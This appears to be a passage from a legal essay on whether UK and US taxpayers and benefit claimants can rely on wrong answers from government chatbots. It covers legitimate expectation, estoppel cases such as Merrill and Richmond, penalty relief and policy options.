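UK courts sometimes hold a public body to what it has led someone to expect, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. *ADML1200*, a page of the internal manual of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, explains how the doctrine applies to wrong advice. HMRC's default position is that wrong advice does not bind it. It has to collect the correct tax, and can give up tax only if doing so saves public money, as when collecting £50 would cost £500. But it must also treat taxpayers fairly, and in exceptional cases a court could find that insisting on the tax would be unfair enough to be an abuse of HMRC's power.

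Wrong advice binds HMRC only if the case meets all six tests in HMRC's *ADML1300*, which describes them as "stretching". Suppose Anna asks GOV.UK Chat LITRG's question about giving a house to a sister, and gets the same false answer that no capital gains tax is due. She gives away her second home, and HMRC later asks her for £20,000.

| HMRC's test | How Anna would probably do |
| --- | --- |
| She made it plain that she wanted fully considered advice and what she would use it for | Fails, because she typed one short question |
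| She gave all the relevant information | Fails, unless she also typed in details such as the home's original cost and current value |
| The advice was clear, unambiguous and without qualification | Uncertain, because the answer was clear but came with reminders to double-check |
| She acted in reliance on the advice | Passes, if she can show that the answer led her to make the gift |
| She would suffer real harm or loss if HMRC applied the law | Passes, if she would have kept the house had she known about the tax |
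| Applying the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power | Fails, unless the circumstances are exceptional |

Anna could hardly have met HMRC's test about fully considered advice, even if she had known about it. If she had explained that she was about to give away her house and wanted advice on the tax, the chatbot might have declined to answer because she was asking for advice. Following the test more carefully therefore makes a user less likely to get an answer they could rely on.

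Showing a loss is also harder than it looks, because HMRC compares Anna's position with the one she would have been in after correct advice. If she would still have given her sister the house, she would have owed the £20,000 in tax either way.

HMRC also says publicly when taxpayers can rely on what it tells them, in a statement it updated in 2023, according to ICAEW's *When can you rely on HMRC guidance?* (2023). Tax Insider's *When HMRC gives wrong advice* summarizes the statement as requiring that it be reasonable for taxpayers to expect to rely on the advice and very unfair for HMRC to depart from it. These conditions sound more generous than the six tests, but Anna would still have to explain why she relied on a chatbot that had warned her.

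### What the warnings and links do to the claim

Users must accept two sets of terms before using GOV.UK Chat. The chatbot's own terms, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), make users "responsible for checking the accuracy" of its answers. The app's terms, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*, state that the app does not publish advice and that users should get professional advice before acting on its content.

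Which? thinks these warnings make it unlikely that a user could overturn a fine or penalty by pointing to the chatbot's error. That is probably right for Anna, because the chatbot links to the pages it used. If one of them explained that a gift to a sister can be taxable, a court could reasonably ask why she didn't read it before giving away a house.

Anna's best reply would be that the government advertised the chatbot as reliable. In its press release, the UK government promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" to people who would otherwise call a helpline or search through web pages. A government that promises reliable answers can't easily argue that it was unreasonable to rely on one. Anna's argument would be strongest when checking the links wouldn't have helped. In the parking example, the chatbot didn't link to the page with the definition that decided the case, so even a resident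 who followed the instructions exactly could have believed the wrong answer.

HMRC could also argue that the answer wasn't its own, because the Government Digital Service, which is part of a different department, runs GOV.UK Chat. The manual's tests cover only specific advice that HMRC gives to individual taxpayers. Anna could reply that the chatbot was summarizing tax guidance on the government's own website, and that she had no reason to care which department ran it.

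She might instead sue the Government Digital Service for negligence, much as Moffatt did with Air Canada. But the app's terms exclude liability for financial losses, including those caused by negligence, as far as the law permits. A court would have to decide whether the law permits that exclusion, and whether a government that offers free information owes each user the duty of care that an airline owes a paying customer.

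### Tax, penalties and complaints

Even with a good case, Anna would have trouble finding an affordable place to bring it. The tax tribunal does not usually decide whether HMRC has kept to its guidance, according to Mondaq's *HMRC's guidance*. The main remedy is judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Lawyers' fees for that could easily use up much of the £20,000.

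A penalty is easier to fight than the tax itself. Tax Adviser describes how HMRC penalized Mark Beardwood after he relied on incorrect official guidance, and how the First-tier Tribunal cleared him in 2018. The article warns that other taxpayers can't count on the same result, and advises them to note the date and time they viewed a web page. If Anna won a similar case, she would escape the penalty but still owe the £20,000.

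A complaint costs less than a court case and can sometimes achieve more. *Insight report: Guidance* (2025), from the office that reviews complaints HMRC has failed to resolve, describes a taxpayer who owed tax because HMRC had wrongly assumed that their job had ended. HMRC then failed to contact them about the debt for three years. It first decided that the case didn't qualify for its concession on such mistakes, but it wrote off the debt after the office asked it to consider its wider discretion. The office also recommended an apology and £200. The case is only loosely comparable to Anna's, because HMRC's mistakes involved its own records, but it shows that HMRC can be more flexible than the formal tests suggest.

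Whichever route Anna chose, she would need proof of what the chatbot told her. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat saves a user's conversations for 90 days and that the government keeps logs for 12 months, separately from users' login identities. HMRC might not ask about the gift until much later, which is a good reason to follow LITRG's advice to take screenshots.

### Merrill's wheat

American courts are stricter than British ones. The leading case began in March 1945, when farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied for insurance from the government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. They told its local agents that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land where they had already sown winter wheat. The agents replied that the whole crop was insurable. But seven weeks earlier, the corporation had published a regulation that excluded spring wheat reseeded on winter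 wheat land. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the corporation refused to pay.

A jury awarded the farmers their loss, and Idaho's highest court agreed. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter (1947), in *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill*, accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the government's agents and assumed that they could have recovered from a private insurer. But he held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is speaking without authority. The regulation applied to the farmers whether or not they had heard of it, because the government had published it in the Federal Register, its official journal.

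The corporation had written this rule itself, somewhat as Air Canada had written its refund policy, but it did so under powers from Congress. Frankfurter treated the regulation as though Congress had enacted it. An agency is therefore still bound by its published regulation even if its staff, or presumably its chatbot, described it wrongly.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented. He thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the Federal Register, and wrote that a farmer who read it all "would never get time to plant any crops". Frankfurter had quoted an old saying that people must turn square corners when they deal with the government, but Jackson saw no reason "why the square corners should constitute a one-way street". A link under a chatbot's answer is much easier to check than the Federal Register, so his objection is weaker when the linked page contains the rule, though not when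 the exception is somewhere else.

### Richmond's pension

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. By law, he would lose the pension if he earned at least 80 percent of his old job's current pay in any one year. Until 1982, people lost the pension only if they reached that limit two years in a row.

In 1986 Richmond had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing his pension. The specialist gave him the old two-year rule and an official 1981 form that stated it. Richmond took the extra work, earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it answers from an outdated page.

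The government won *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) in the US Supreme Court. Richmond had invoked estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, based the decision on the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorized the payment. Congress had authorized pensions for people who met the conditions, and Richmond didn't meet them. If estoppel could override such conditions, Kennedy argued, officials who disliked a new limit on benefits could undo it by telling people that it didn't apply.

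Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but called the constitutional argument "a red herring", because Congress had already set aside money for the pension program. Stevens also pointed out that the overtime pay had reduced the loss. Richmond earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than he had averaged in earlier years. If a court had measured his loss as the Canadian tribunal measured Moffatt's, by comparing his finances with what they would have been without the false statement, it might have awarded him much less than $3,993.

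Justice Thurgood Marshall would have paid Richmond, who had asked the right office the right question and followed its answer. An appeals board thought Richmond had asked the wrong office, because the specialist worked for the Navy and the Office of Personnel Management ran the pension. The board presumed that the Office of Personnel Management would have told him about the change, but the outdated form was that office's own. Similarly, HMRC could try to blame the Government Digital Service for a wrong answer about tax, and a taxpayer could reply that the guidance was HMRC's.

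In Richmond, the Supreme Court left open whether estoppel could ever work against the federal government when no payment from the Treasury is involved. By then it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. The opinion also explains why a claim like Moffatt's would fail. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some wrongs by its employees, but it excludes misrepresentation, whether negligent or intentional. Someone misled by America.gov about a benefit would therefore have little chance of getting damages, even if they could prove that the government had never tested the chatbot. City and state chatbots, such as New York's, may fall under different rules.

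### Relief from tax penalties

US tax law protects some people who follow wrong advice, but only from penalties. *Request for Abatement of Penalties* (Fuller, 2000), a memorandum by an IRS lawyer, sets out the conditions. The IRS must cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by one of its officers or employees if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing, gave adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the answer. The answer must also apply the law to the facts the taxpayer submitted and reach a conclusion. The provision was still in the tax code in October 2025, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes the code.

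Suppose a taxpayer follows a wrong answer, underpays by $3,000 and faces a $600 penalty. The provision could cancel the $600, but the taxpayer would still owe the $3,000.

Fuller's memorandum shows how narrow the protection is. An IRS revenue officer had apparently promised in writing that the agency would drop some taxpayers' penalties if they paid their tax, but the IRS refused to honor the promises. Fuller concluded that the provision didn't apply because the taxpayers hadn't made a specific written request, and because the promises came after the conduct that led to the penalties and didn't apply tax law to facts submitted in writing.

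A taxpayer's question to a chatbot and its answer are both in writing, but whether the answer meets the other conditions depends on how the chatbot works. An IRS employee may have written a scripted answer, but it will rarely apply the law to one taxpayer's facts. A language model can do that if the user types in enough details, but no officer or employee has written or read the answer. The taxpayer could argue that the IRS adopted whatever its chatbot generates, as the Hamm court decided about the clinic. The IRS could reply that Congress chose the words "officer or employee" and that a warning on the screen made it unreasonable to rely on the answer. I think the IRS would have the stronger argument under the current wording, but Congress or the IRS could easily settle the issue by treating a saved chatbot conversation as written advice.

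A taxpayer who wanted to escape the tax itself would need estoppel. Fuller lists five things they would have to prove, including that the IRS made an error of fact rather than law. A chatbot that misstates a tax rule makes an error of law. Courts have also usually held that relying on a statement that contradicts the law is unreasonable, although a few have left room for exceptions when the wrong advice affects the basic fairness of the agency's decision.

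### What the Administrative Conference recommended

Blank and Osofsky's research led to *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), the official recommendation of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). ACUS found that agencies generally take the position that users can't rely on automated guidance. It saw a particular danger in tools that let people type in their own circumstances, since users may assume the answer accounts for all of those details when it doesn't.

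ACUS asked agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance on a tool's answers should be a defense against a penalty, and to announce their decision prominently. It did not ask them to honor the answers. An agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers should tell users so, including in a written record of the conversation with the date and time. An agency could fully comply with this recommendation by giving every user a transcript with a note that the answers are not binding.

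The transcript would still be valuable because it would show what the tool said, which is often the hardest thing to prove after a phone call. ACUS also wants agencies to publish the questions and answers programmed into their tools, so that outsiders can look for mistakes. That works for a scripted chatbot, but no agency can publish in advance everything a language model might write. For tools whose answers change as they learn, ACUS asks only for information about how the agency develops and maintains the learning process, so users of these tools need the transcript even more.

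The IRS has made little visible progress on the recommendation that agencies regularly evaluate their tools. Four years after that recommendation, the IRS had still not checked the accuracy of its collection chatbot. It had also credited automated chatbots with reducing phone calls, but TIGTA found that the IRS couldn't support this claim without analyzing the chatbots' performance. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations in 2026, including one to set standards for judging how well its chat applications work.

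The IRS also plans to make its chatbots more conversational. According to ImproveIRS, the agency has accepted a proposal to have them remember what a user said earlier in a session. This would save people from repeating themselves, but it would also make the answers seem more personal, which ACUS warned about.

### Should people be able to rely on the answers?

The best-known rulings on wrong official advice concern staff and published guidance, not chatbots, so it is still uncertain how a court or an ombudsman would treat an answer from GOV.UK Chat or America.gov. A legislature could decide the question before a case arises.

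Fairness is the main reason to protect users. The government chose to offer the chatbot, encouraged people to use it, and is the only one able to fix it. If users always bear the loss, the people who lose most will be those who relied on the chatbot because they couldn't afford an accountant and had nobody else to ask.

One argument against protection is that it would cost public money. If a chatbot wrongly told 1,000 people that they owed no tax on something, and each of them owed £2,000, honoring the answer would cost £2 million. Kennedy also worried that agencies would have to defend themselves against endless claims, many of them imaginary. Marshall replied that lower courts had been open to such claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable effect on public finances. A saved transcript would make imaginary claims easier to dismiss, but it wouldn't stop people from repeating a question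 until the chatbot gave the answer they wanted.

Honoring wrong answers would also treat people unequally. If Anna's neighbor also gave a house to a sister but asked an accountant first, the neighbor would pay £20,000 and Anna would pay nothing. Someone who asked the chatbot a day later and got the right answer would pay too. Parliament decided who should pay this tax, and a chatbot's random error is a poor reason to exempt someone who owes it.

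Kennedy also worried that agencies would protect themselves by giving "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people with little money would suffer most. This objection is serious, but weaker for chatbots than it was for the Navy's personnel office. Governments offer chatbots partly to reduce the number of phone calls, so switching one off would bring some of those calls back. An agency might still stop its chatbot from answering questions on subjects where mistakes are expensive, such as capital gains tax, though Anna's experience suggests that might be reasonable.

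Waiving penalties avoids most of these problems, because everyone would still pay the same tax and an agency would have little reason to give less guidance. It seems unfair to punish people for following the government's own answer, and a warning on the screen makes it only slightly less unfair.

But waiving penalties doesn't help people who go without a benefit because a chatbot wrongly told them they didn't qualify. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1989, after the Supreme Court had ruled against a woman who applied late for Social Security benefits. If an employee's misinformation stops someone from applying for certain benefits, the Social Security Administration now treats them as having applied on the day they were misinformed or the day they became eligible, whichever is later.

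Extending this rule to official chatbots would answer much of the case against protection, because it would pay people only what the legislature had already decided they should have and put them in the same position as everyone else who qualified. The 1989 law refers to misinformation from "any officer or employee", so Congress would probably have to add chatbots explicitly. Claimants would also need a record of the conversation, and few people take a screenshot when a chatbot tells them not to apply.
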